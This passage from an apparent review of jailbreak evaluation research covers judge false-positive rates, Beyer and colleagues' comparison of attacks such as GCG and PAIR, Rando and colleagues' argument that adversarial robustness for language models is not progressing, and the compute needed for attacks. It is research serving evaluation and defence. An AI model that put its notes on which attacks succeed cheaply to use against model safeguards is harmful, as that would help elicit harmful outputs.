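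That correction can be too large when the attack has collected several flagged replies to one request. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful. The paper recommends collecting several for this reason. However, independence is doubtful, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

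Beyer and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, with the same threshold and two of the same models, so some of the gain from drawing 50 replies probably comes from false successes. They examined false positives on a human-labelled subset of their data, but the rates in the table above are not corrected for them.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that another decade of work on adversarial machine learning may produce little meaningful progress. They first called their paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, then retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for the ICML 2026 conference.

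Rando and colleagues start from the fact that image robustness remains largely unsolved although it is a simple problem. An error is a wrong label, the attacker may change each pixel only by a limited amount, such as 8/255, and the gradient leads towards the worst case. None of this holds for harmful replies from a language model. Harm has no formal definition, and no limit on the input makes sense because the model should never give such a reply, whatever the prompt. The attacker therefore has to search a practically endless set of texts and optimise a stand-in for harm, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing. Rando and colleagues consider the available search methods close to random, and note that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do.

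Of the five attacks Beyer and colleagues examined, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts as they ran. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of how harmful the replies were hardly changed as the attacks ran. More computation therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger test, and if results stop improving with more computation, a tester can't infer that few successful prompts remain.

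Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing harmful replies should be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain content in every context. They answer that the same content can take many forms, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never produce. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be progress in the average case, with little change in the worst case.

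Another objection is that making failures rare may be enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive, as in ordinary computer security, rather than seek perfect robustness. But the compute measured for an attack is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs. Someone who had tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GCG alone would have put the figure at 400 trillion operations, when templates needed 23 trillion.

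For research aimed at scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, such as one where the attacker can add only a prefix of fixed length. Testers could then compare attacks on the same search space with the same number of passes, as AttackBench does for images. They would still need a reliable way to recognise a harmful reply.
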